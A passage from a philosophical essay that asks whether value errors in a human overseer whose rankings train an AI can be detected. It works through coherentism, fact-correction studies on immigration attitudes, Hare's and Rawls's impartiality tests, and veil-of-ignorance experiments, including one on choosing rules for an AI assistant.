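(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1.

Their agreement has changed nothing. Roche notes that twenty agreeing witnesses of this kind would still leave the probability at 0.1.

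Independence also matters, because a second witness who only copies the first adds nothing. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, remark that several sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source. A partly copied report adds more than a full copy but less than an independent report, as the table shows.

| Witnesses | Before any report | After one names Smith | After both name Smith |
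|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, independent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Right half the time, but the second copies the first half the time | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Right half the time, but the second always copies the first | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both guess | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The result for guessers doesn't depend on these numbers. Michael Huemer proved it for two witnesses in 1997, and Erik Olsson later proved it more generally. If reports are independent given the facts, and none of them makes the claim more probable alone, they don't make it more probable together. Lewis had expected this, but Laurence BonJour, who defended a purer form of coherentism, had argued in 1985 that enough independent agreement could make a story credible even if no single witness had any credibility.

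If twenty witnesses all name Smith, but each one's word carries no information, their agreement is no evidence that he is guilty. With ten suspects, such a witness must be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. The chance that all twenty name Smith is then 0.1^20, whether he is guilty and they are all telling the truth or he is innocent and they are all lying. BonJour's position is tempting because twenty liars are very unlikely to pick the same man, but twenty such witnesses are just as unlikely to all tell the truth.

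Both conditions are hard to meet when the witnesses are the overseer's own judgments. She ranks B above A and B above C, and would rank a thousand other pairs consistently with these, but she works out every ranking by multiplying by 0.3, so the later rankings only repeat the first. Her judgments about children and neighbours are more independent, but they bear on the ethnic group only if her theory of closeness is right. We would also need a reason to think that any of these judgments carries information about what matters, and Brandt said nobody had supplied one. Voting among several overseers depends on similar conditions.

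Roche thinks coherentists can accept the mathematics. He borrows BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York. If Norman's clairvoyance is reliable, his belief makes it more likely that the President is there, even if Norman has no evidence that his powers work. A belief can therefore carry information without yet being justified, and coherentists can say that justification comes from its fit with other beliefs. This seems a fair defence of coherentism in general. But applying it to values requires people's moral judgments to be linked to moral truth roughly as Norman's visions are linked to the President's movements. Someone who worries about lock-in has no reason to grant that link for the overseer's discount.

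Huemer came to doubt his original proof. In 2011 he proposed different definitions of independence and of lacking credibility, under which agreement can raise the probability of a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he showed only that agreement can do this under his definitions, not that it must.

### More coherent, less probable

Even with independent and informative sources, greater coherence doesn't always mean greater probability. Bovens and Hartmann proved this without having to choose a definition of coherence. Suppose three sources each report something different. Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that all three claims are true, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities that exactly one, two or three of them are false. Let x be the chance that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the chance that it does so if the claim is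 true. (For the better witnesses against Smith, x was 1/9.) After all three reports, the probability that everything in them is true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of claims. The first has values of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 for a₀ to a₃, and the second has 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05. With quite reliable sources (x = 0.1), the second set is more probable, at 0.65 against 0.61. With less reliable ones (x = 0.5), the first is more probable, at 0.17 against 0.15. The order flips because reliable sources seldom make two false reports at once, so the second set's large a₂ barely lowers its probability until the sources become less reliable.

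The standard measures of coherence depend only on these prior probabilities. Any such measure must rank one of the two sets higher or rank them equally. If it ranks one higher, that set is less likely to be true at one of the levels of reliability. If it ranks them equally, it is wrong at both levels. Olsson proved a separate result with a similar implication, using two witnesses who give identical reports.

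Coherence can still be a useful rule of thumb despite these theorems. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability, for almost all the well-known measures of coherence. Incoherence also remains a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. But the theorems already assume somewhat reliable sources, the conditions most favorable to coherence. Brandt asked whether moral judgments meet those conditions.

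### How much lock-in there is

This Caligula is imaginary, and few real people are nearly as coherent. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct herself by thinking harder, but it suggests that an outside tester would have many inconsistencies to find.

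A system can also look more coherent than it is. Catherine Elgin warns that beliefs may owe their mutual support to "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". The values of the overseer who believes in closeness seemed coherent only because nobody had asked her about certain people. Suppose a tester asks her about a member of the disfavoured group who has lived next door to her for twenty years, and a stranger from her own ethnic group in a distant city. Closeness seems to favour the neighbour, while the weight of three-tenths favours the stranger. If she says that closeness means shared ancestry, she keeps the discount, but her feelings about neighbours no longer support it, and an adopted child would cause her the same difficulty.

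The lock-in claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak claim is that some value errors would survive every cross-check in a sufficiently consistent overseer, so passing every check doesn't prove that her values are right. If there are value errors at all, the proof about weights and the example of Caligula make a very good case for this. The strong claim is that the value errors of real overseers usually survive. Neither the proof nor the example supports that, because both assume complete consistency.

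Supporting the strong claim would require evidence about what people do when they discover a conflict. The neighbour gives the overseer a reason to drop the discount, but the overseer could instead make an exception for neighbours and keep the discount for everyone else in the group. If people usually make such exceptions, cross-checking could make lock-in worse, because each exception would leave the next tester with one fewer conflict to find.

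## The case that most value errors rest on factual errors

The relief overseer who consistently discounts a group is a hypothetical case. People who discount a real group usually make claims about it, for instance that its members feel less pain or bring their troubles on themselves, and evidence can show whether such claims are true. Several philosophers think that most bad values rest on false beliefs of this kind. If they are right, ordinary fact-checking, which does have ground truth, could detect most value errors.

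### How much the facts could settle

The argument comes mainly from moral realists, who hold that moral questions have correct answers independent of anyone's opinion. They have to explain why people disagree so much about those answers, and one explanation is that people disagree about the facts. Richard Boyd made the boldest claim in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes him as expecting that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about the moral questions of ordinary life.

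David Brink made a weaker claim in 1989, that "many" moral disagreements depend on disagreements about fact. He had already argued in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness* (1984) that coherentist reasoning can in principle resolve genuine moral disputes, so he never relied on facts alone. *A Realist Reply* (2019), Pomona College lecture notes on that article, explains why he still expects disputes to last. Brink thinks good actions and policies are those that promote human flourishing, and it is hard to establish what makes people flourish. One student in the class objected that social scientists can investigate this only after someone has settled what flourishing is. Even with that settled, the relief overseer could know exactly what makes people flourish and still count some people's flourishing at three-tenths.

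Peter Railton set out the most detailed version in 1986. He starts with the claim that what is good for a person is roughly what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and reasoned perfectly. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so those are good for him. Railton adds that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that it will be hard for this kind of account to do everything Railton wants it to do.

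When Railton moves from one person's good to what is morally right, he adds a condition besides full information. He defines the right arrangement as the one that would be rational if everyone were fully informed and *everyone's interests counted equally*. By that standard 0.3 is the wrong weight. But the equal counting comes from the definition, and the overseer wouldn't find it even by learning every fact about the group. Railton accepts that his account doesn't give every rational person a reason to be moral regardless of what she wants.

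Railton describes one way a value error could have observable effects. A society that discounts a group's interests creates discontent in that group, which may lead to low morale, protest or revolt, even if everyone had believed the society was just. An overseer who had expected a quiet district would then have to explain a failed prediction. Railton warns that the signal is unreliable, since a discounted group may be too scattered or frightened to protest. The overseer could also keep her rankings, accept that they cause unrest, and budget for more guards.

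### Taking the factual premises away

To find out whether a value error rests on a factual one, we can change the factual belief behind the verdict and see whether the verdict changes too. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2019) suggests a quick form of this test for capital punishment, which is to ask whether you would change your view if you learned that the other side was right about deterrence. A fuller version has four steps.

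1. State the verdict, and list every factual belief that supports it.
2. Strike out any belief that evidence could not settle without someone first settling a moral question.
3. Suppose that all the false beliefs left on the list were corrected together.
4. See whether the verdict changes, and by how much.

The second step matters because some moral claims look like factual ones. The claim that members of a group are "not really human", for example, sounds like a mistake about biology. Smyth quotes Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, who wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. Peter was addressing Jews directly and demanding to know why they would not believe, so he can't have thought that they lacked the power to understand him. He called them inhuman because they denied that Jesus was the son of God, and he was right that they denied it, so a biologist could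 not have corrected him.

The third step corrects the beliefs together because a verdict may rest on more than one of them. If the overseer thinks that the group both suffers less and will waste the aid, correcting only one of these beliefs might not change her ranking.

Applied to the relief overseer, the test separates two people who so far look identical. Let s be how much she thinks a member of the group suffers from a given injury, compared with anyone else, and let v be how much she thinks a given amount of that person's suffering matters. The weight she puts on the injury is

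w = s × v.

One overseer believes that members of the group suffer only three-tenths as much as others, and cares about all suffering equally (s = 0.3, v = 1). Another knows that they suffer just as much, but gives their suffering only three-tenths of the weight (s = 1, v = 0.3). Both overseers end up with a weight of 0.3 and rank the three programmes B, C, A, so only the test can distinguish them. But the test can mislead when an overseer makes half of each mistake.

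| What the overseer gets wrong | s | v | Weight before correction | Weight after | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the group suffers | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | A, C, B |
| How much its suffering matters | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | B, C, A |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A, C, B |

Once she has the facts, the overseer in the last row changes her ranking completely and ends up with the same order as someone who counts everyone equally. But she still gives members of the group six-tenths of the weight she gives other people, so part of her mistake was about values. She would still put a programme that spares four other people above one that spares six members of the group, since 6 × 0.6 is 3.6. A changed verdict shows that a false belief caused some of the error. To find out whether it caused all of it, the tester has to check the weight the overseer gives the group after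 learning the facts.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

People can know a fact without having it in mind, as smokers can know the statistics on smoking and not think of them when they light a cigarette. Richard Brandt, who objected to reflective equilibrium on the grounds that confidence is no evidence of truth, tried to allow for this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed testing whether a desire survives repeated and vivid exposure to the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the facts to mind at the moments when they bear on what she wants. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would fade. Brandt allowed only facts and logic into the treatment, excluding moral persuasion and pressure from a therapist whose approval the person wants.

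For the relief overseer, this might mean that before she ranks any two programmes, she watches film of the injuries each would prevent, with the group's victims shown in the same detail as the others. She agreed long ago that the harm is the same, but she may never have pictured it. If her discount on the group's injuries shrinks towards zero over several months, it depended on her not picturing the harm, and Brandt would call it irrational.

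The discount might also survive repeated exposure to the facts. Brandt accepted that whatever survives is rational in his sense, so a person whose discount was fixed firmly enough in childhood could pass his test. Repetition can also weaken the wrong values. An overseer who watches injuries every day may stop caring about anyone's, and it would be odd to conclude that her concern for the victims had been irrational all along. One could reply that the numbness comes from fatigue rather than from the facts, but then someone has to decide which changes in values count as responses to the facts, and that decision looks a lot like a value judgment.

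### Disagreements that outlast the facts

Brandt had earlier looked for moral disagreements that facts could not explain. In his fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, published in 1954, he learned that children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told him that nobody objected. Most white Americans would have objected, so Brandt looked for a difference in belief that would explain the difference in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his informants believed neither that animals were unable to feel pain nor that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

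Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices take their meaning from the surrounding culture, so an outsider can't be sure that he and his informants are judging the same thing. This is a fair warning about any single interview, but if the objection holds as far as she takes it, Boyd can't claim that people have an underlying agreement either. The Hopi case is also a problem for Brandt's later theory, because Hopi adults had seen the birds die and it is hard to suppose that they lacked vivid acquaintance with the facts.

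John Doris and Alexandra Plakias have based an argument on a larger body of evidence that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen collected in the 1990s. Nisbett and Cohen think that many white southerners in the United States belong to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult with force or lose his standing. They sent hundreds of employers letters from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old with one conviction. In some letters he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and dared him to step outside. In others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Across 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike.

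In a laboratory study, an experimenter's accomplice bumped into male students from the South and the North in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in the insulted southerners and about 35% in the insulted northerners. Testosterone rose by about 14% in the southerners and about 5% in the northerners.

Doris and Plakias can't see what factual disagreement would explain this, since everybody agrees that the applicant's rival had insulted him. But a southern employer might hold a different factual belief, such as that a man who walks away from such a challenge will face worse ones later, or that this applicant is unlikely to kill again. The letters didn't test for either belief. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser have a different doubt, that the two regions may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of the violence.

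*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes a study of Chinese and American students that comes closer to ruling out a factual explanation, because the researchers also asked about the facts. The students read about a town where a mob would riot and kill many people unless the authorities punished someone for a murder, so the authorities framed an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong, and Chinese students tended to say it was right. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

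Fitzpatrick points out that both groups seem to care about individual liberty and peace in the community, and differ over how to trade one against the other. He finds this less troubling for realists than a clash of basic principles. But the relief overseer also agrees with her critics that suffering is bad, and differs from them over how much it matters.

His main reply is that these are snap judgments. People absorb the norms around them without noticing and rarely compare them with their other beliefs, so the disagreements might disappear if both sides reflected. Smyth answers that this is only a conjecture about what people would do. The conjecture also changes the subject, because if two sides that already agree on the facts must still reflect to resolve their disagreement, the argument again depends on coherence and faces the same objections.

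### Facts that arrive after the verdict

Boyd's claim requires that false beliefs cause bad values, but they may often be the result of bad values instead. Smyth gives the example of someone who says we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. If we proved that they don't, he would probably still want to exterminate them, because he finds them disgusting and mentioned disease only to have a reason to give when asked. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks most moral judgments work like this.

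Smyth supposes that gut feeling explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual belief explains the other 25%. If two people disagree, the chance that factual beliefs explain both their views is then 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and the chance that gut feeling explains both is about 56%. In the remaining 38% of cases, correcting the facts might move one side. These figures aren't a real estimate, because the 75% is only an illustration and multiplying assumes that each person's reason for a view is independent of the other's, which seems unlikely when both are arguing about the same policy. But they do show how far Boyd's "almost all" would have to be reduced if Haidt is even roughly right.

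Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested the direction of influence between moral judgments and factual beliefs in *What Dilemma?* (2013). They found that the more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This held for invented dilemmas and for real issues such as capital punishment. They then had people read essays about whether capital punishment is inherently right or wrong. The essays contained no information about its consequences, but they changed readers' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

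This makes the relief overseer's testimony hard to use. If she says that she discounts the group because its members suffer less, she may have adopted that belief because she already discounted them. When the medical records prove her wrong, she can find another reason to discount them. In the fourth step of the test, someone therefore has to correct her belief and observe how she responds, rather than rely on her prediction.

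Even a value that began with a fact can persist independently of it. Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* suggests that rules of sexual purity may have spread because they protected people from diseases that nobody understood. Many people who now understand those diseases as well as anyone still value purity. If the overseer's grandparents discounted the group because of a false belief about it, she could have inherited the discount without the belief, leaving no factual error to correct.

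### Correcting beliefs about immigrants

Survey experiments on immigration come closest to running the test on real people. Many people hold false beliefs about immigrants that official statistics can correct, so researchers can compare the attitudes of people who saw the correction with those of people who did not.

The most discouraging results for this case come from correcting people's beliefs about numbers. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments, spread over 11 years, in which some respondents received the correct figure. They lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed. The researchers suggest that people may overestimate the number because they dislike immigration, which would fit what Liu and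 Ditto found.

Facts about what immigrants are like had more effect. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), gave half of their American participants five statistics, including immigrants' rates of unemployment and imprisonment. Attitudes to legal immigrants already in the country improved, mostly among people who started out more hostile, and the improvement was still there a month later. Haaland and Roth, in *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration* (2020), addressed a single premise, that immigrants harm the job prospects of people already there. Respondents who read research finding no such harm became more supportive of immigration, in both their stated policy views and the petitions they signed.

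These results are consistent if correcting a belief changes an attitude only when the attitude depends on that belief. Hardly anyone opposes immigration because of the exact foreign-born share of the population, so correcting that figure doesn't remove a reason for opposing it. But people do oppose immigration because they worry about jobs. The results therefore give some support to the factual-error view, as long as the corrected belief is one of the person's reasons. However, none of the experiments measured how much weight respondents gave to an immigrant's interests compared with a citizen's. Someone who learns that immigrants won't take her job may support admitting more of them without caring about them any more than before.

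### What Hitchens learned

It isn't always clear whether a change of mind corrects a factual error. The journalist Christopher Hitchens had treated waterboarding as something short of torture. Interrogators who use it pour water over a prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning. In 2008 Hitchens underwent it for *Vanity Fair*, stopped it within seconds, and wrote that it was torture.

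Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, has wondered what Hitchens could have learned from being waterboarded. Hitchens must have known beforehand that waterboarding was very unpleasant, since otherwise there would have been no point in using it on prisoners. Alexander compares him to Mary, from the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, and Jackson asks whether she learns anything when she first sees red.

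On one reading, Hitchens corrected a factual mistake. He already thought waterboarding was "very unpleasant" but underestimated how unpleasant. On the other, he had judged its severity about right, and the experience made him care more. His later views could help decide between the two. If he had come to care more about what happens to prisoners, his opinion of other harsh methods, such as keeping prisoners awake for days, should have shifted too. If he had only misjudged waterboarding, he would have had no reason to rethink those methods.

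The factual reading seems more natural to me, because people say of such experiences that they "had no idea". But experience does not always make people more merciful. The same Slate Star Codex post describes its writer's great-grandmother, a kind and forgiving woman who became more vengeful after someone close to her was murdered. If Hitchens learned a fact about drowning, perhaps she learned one about loss. Anyone who counts his change as knowledge and hers as distortion needs a reason beyond the experiences themselves.

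First-hand experience would also do less for the relief overseer than it did for Hitchens. If she went without clean water for a month and found it twice as bad as she had thought, she would value A at 6, B at 8 and C at 7. She would still rank them B, C, A, because she would have learned how bad the harm is, and she already agreed that it was equally bad for everyone.

### How much is left

Nobody has counted how many value errors rest on false beliefs, so "most" remains a guess. The immigration experiments make it reasonable to think that many do, at least in part, but the cases of the Hopi birds and the framed prisoner make "almost all" hard to believe. An organisation that trains a model on an overseer's rankings should still check her factual premises first, because someone can find out whether they are true.

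But fact-checking removes the discounts that rested on false beliefs and leaves those that rested on no other belief. An overseer who still gives the group three-tenths weight after a thorough check is therefore more likely to be someone whom no further fact will persuade.

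## The case for impartiality tests

An overseer who knows all the facts about the group, and still counts its suffering at three-tenths, might change her mind if she imagined being one of its members. Impartiality tests rely on this possibility by having her consider the same choice from positions other than her own, without giving her new facts about injuries or recovery times. In the philosopher R. M. Hare's version, she goes through every position her rule affects and checks whether she would still accept the rule there. In the version developed by the economist John Harsanyi and by Rawls, she chooses a rule without knowing which position will be hers.

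### Trading places

Hare thought that anyone who says "ought" is committed to judging all similar cases alike, a requirement called universalizability. The article *Richard Hare* gives the example of someone who says it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, but not wrong for you to break the same promise to me if our roles were reversed and everything else were the same. Something is wrong with that person's reasoning, whatever we think about promises.

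The requirement that a rule be universal is weak by itself. A universal rule can't refer to particular individuals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* notes that "Greek" is a general term, just as "man" is. "Count harm to Greeks at three-tenths of its full weight" is therefore as universal in form as "count all harm equally", so the relief overseer's rule meets the requirement.

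Hare added a step in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He imagined a creditor who is himself in debt and wants to jail his own debtor, as the law allows. If the creditor says that he *ought* to jail his debtor, he commits himself to a rule under which his own creditor should jail him, and he probably won't accept that. Hare thought the argument would work even if the creditor had no debts, because the rule would still imply that he should go to jail if he were ever in the debtor's situation.

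Now suppose the relief overseer can fund either Programme A, which would help ten people in the group, or Programme B, which would help four people outside it, but not both. She prefers B. She then imagines being one of the ten, with the same injury as the other thirteen people, and finding out that an official gave her suffering a weight of three-tenths. If she would object, she can't sincerely say that officials ought to follow the rule. Hare's more demanding test in *Moral Thinking* (1981) requires her to imagine all fourteen positions and give equal weight to the preferences she would have in each. She would want A in ten positions and B in four, equally strongly in each, so A wins, as it would if the group's suffering had a weight of 1.

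### The fanatic

She might not object, though. Hare admitted in 1963 that a fanatic could escape his argument. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes a Nazi so committed to the cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish. A fanatical overseer could likewise consider every position and accept the rule in each, saying that if she had been born into the group, her own suffering should count at three-tenths.

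Hare later tried to close this gap by treating an ideal as one more preference, weighted only by its strength and the number of people who share it. Suppose everyone's wish to escape injury is equally strong. A satisfies ten of those wishes and B satisfies four, so the overseer's desire to put the group last would change the result only if it were stronger than six of those wishes combined. Hare thought a person with such a strong desire was possible but unlikely.

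But many people may share her ideal. If 700 townspeople each want the group to come last, with a strength of 0.01, their wishes add up to 7. B now satisfies preferences worth 11 and A still satisfies 10, so the town's prejudice makes the test favour B. Hare could exclude preferences about how other people fare. He sometimes asked only for impartiality between interests, which would exclude them. He called the question of which preferences to include "unfinished business". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that having several options is awkward for a theory meant to follow from the logic of moral words.

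### Not knowing who she will be

Rawls's veil of ignorance deals with the fanatic differently. *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service* describes people behind the veil as choosing principles to further their own interests, without knowing their race, ethnicity, sex, wealth, talents, or religious and political convictions. A fanatic can't rely on her ideal there, because she doesn't know that she holds it.

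Suppose the three relief programmes would help 21 different people, and the overseer will be one of them. The table shows her chance of being spared under each programme, first if she is equally likely to be any of the 21, and then if she is three-tenths as likely to be each person in the group as each person outside it.

| Programme | Group members spared | Others spared | Chance with equal odds | Chance with group members' odds at three-tenths |
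|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10/21 = 48% | 3/10.5 = 29% |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4/21 = 19% | 4/10.5 = 38% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 7/21 = 33% | 3.5/10.5 = 33% |

With equal odds, she would rank A first, then C, then B out of self-interest. To keep B first, she would have to prefer a 19% chance of being spared to a 48% chance, so the weight of 0.3 fails.

The last column restores her original order, B, C, A. In this lottery, the odds replace the weights, so giving everyone equal odds amounts to counting everyone equally. An overseer who rejects equal weights has no obvious reason to accept equal odds. Like the other checks that can tell 0.3 from 1, this test can find the error only if a value is built into it first.

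### Average income or the worst-off

Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose. Harsanyi thought they would pick the arrangement with the highest average utility, or well-being. Rawls thought they would make the worst-off as well off as possible, which he called the difference principle. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave student volunteers a practice problem in which the two rules favor different choices. The table gives yearly household incomes for five income classes, with averages that assume the classes are the same size.

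| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| Second | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| Fourth | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

If we treat income as utility, the first distribution is best under Harsanyi's rule and the fourth is best under Rawls's. Someone who wants the highest average, but only after guaranteeing everyone $14,000, would choose the third. The third would also be best under Harsanyi's rule if extra money mattered less to the rich than to the poor, for instance if utility rose with the logarithm of income.

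In the experiments, groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland chose a rule for dividing money among themselves before they knew their own shares. In most versions, the experimenters then assigned the shares at random. Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters had told groups to vote after five minutes of discussion. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, one chose Rawls's, ten chose the highest average, and about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. One student wanted to be rich, but without "the feeling that there are people hungry". The groups agreed less about the size of the minimum, which averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites and $19,700 in Poland.

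Frohlich and Oppenheimer think such agreement has some moral authority because the students had to reason impartially. They also observe that people readily agree on which arrangements are grossly unfair, usually ones that give someone's interests almost no weight, but find it much harder to agree on the fairest balance. Impartiality tests may therefore be better at ruling out weights like 0.3 than at finding the right rule. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which people who first stated their moral views behind a veil made less selfish choices. However, their choices also moved further apart, towards opposing ideals.

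Even the relief case is less clear under Rawls's rule. Whichever programme the overseer funds, someone else suffers the full harm, so A, B and C rank equally under a rule based only on the worst-off person. Rawls didn't apply his procedure to medical rationing, and *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that philosophers disagree about what people behind the veil would choose there. Some egalitarians would toss a coin between sending a lifeboat to five people and sending it to one, but most of the public respondents in that survey would send it to the five.

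### Who gets a place

Someone also has to decide who is in the lottery. Hare was willing to imagine being a stove, a mountain or a tree, but thought it made no difference, because he couldn't care what happened to him if he were one. By that reasoning, the lottery should include animals that can care what happens to them. Rawls's parties think of themselves as free and equal moral persons, which seems to leave animals out.

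Suppose the relief overseer can spare either four people or twenty oxen the same amount of suffering. If she could be any of the 24, she has a 20/24 chance of being an ox and should help the oxen. If she could only be one of the people, she should help them. She can't use the veil to decide who belongs in the lottery, because she has to know that before she can work out the odds. Future people raise a further problem, since a well that lasts fifty years may affect how many people are born, in which case the number of places in the lottery depends on her choice. An overseer could also leave the disfavoured group out of the lottery, which would give its members zero weight even though the lottery would be fair among everyone else.

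### The footbridge and other dilemmas

Psychologists have studied how the veil affects people's judgments, often using two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the trolley case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, 69% of participants rejected the sacrifice in a footbridge dilemma. A common explanation is that the death is a side effect in the trolley case but part of the plan in the footbridge case.

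Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked some participants to imagine that they were equally likely to be any of the six people in the footbridge case, and to say what they would want purely for their own sake. They would have a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a 1 in 6 chance if he isn't. They then answered the usual question of whether pushing him is acceptable, and more of them approved than in a comparison group that had skipped the exercise.

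The exercise's effect depended on impartial odds as well as on thinking about chances. In a further experiment with 735 people, Huang and colleagues described a driverless car that could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Some participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, which gave them equal odds of being each person. Others imagined those chances reversed. Participants given equal odds later approved more often of saving the pedestrians than those given the reversed odds.

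In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take the findings as further support for consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. But people who object to pushing the man usually think it matters how he dies. People behind this veil considered only their own chances of survival, which are the same whether someone pushes them or a trolley hits them by accident. The exercise therefore excludes the objection without answering it. These judgments can also change without a veil. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2016), Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues found that people who considered the trolley and footbridge cases together tended to give up the distinction between intended and incidental deaths.

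The experiment closest to the relief overseer's situation involved a real donation. American participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India or to one that would cure one person in the United States, and the researchers would carry out one randomly selected participant's choice (Suttie, *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, 2019). Participants in the veil group imagined a 2 in 3 chance of being one of the Indian patients and a 1 in 3 chance of being the American (Marketplace, *Want to be fair?*, 2020). They were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

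Someone who picks the American charity only for the patients' sake must be giving an Indian patient less than half the weight of an American one. If she switches after the exercise, her new choice fits any weight above one half, such as 0.6 or 1. The experiment therefore shows that the veil can move people towards impartiality, but it doesn't measure how far they move.

In other experiments the veil may simply have made people less selfish. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Older participants normally opposed giving it to the younger patient, but supported it after imagining they might be either patient. The relief overseer has nothing to gain from her discount, so evidence that the veil reduces selfishness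 gives little reason to think it would change her mind.

### Choosing rules for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil on rules for an AI system in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four, where some positions had far more trees than others. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Only some participants knew their position when they chose.

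People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew their position in four of the five studies. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of choosing that rule were 2.6 times as high. The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked them to choose again. Among those in the second study who had chosen to help the worst-off but now stood to gain by switching, 66% of the veil group kept their rule, compared with 30% of the others. The veil did not make people more likely to keep the other rule, which was to maximise the harvest. Among those who had chosen it and now stood to gain by switching, 29% of the veil group kept it, compared with 33% of the others.

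Weidinger and colleagues think that concern for fairness explains the results better than fear of a bad outcome. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. However, people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they made on other grounds. Wording may have mattered too. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced descriptions that mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect of the veil on which rule people chose.

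Most people behind this veil chose to help the worst-off, but only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose Rawls's rule. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI study offered only two rules, so nobody could choose a rule that combined a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed rules in future.

### Changing only the name

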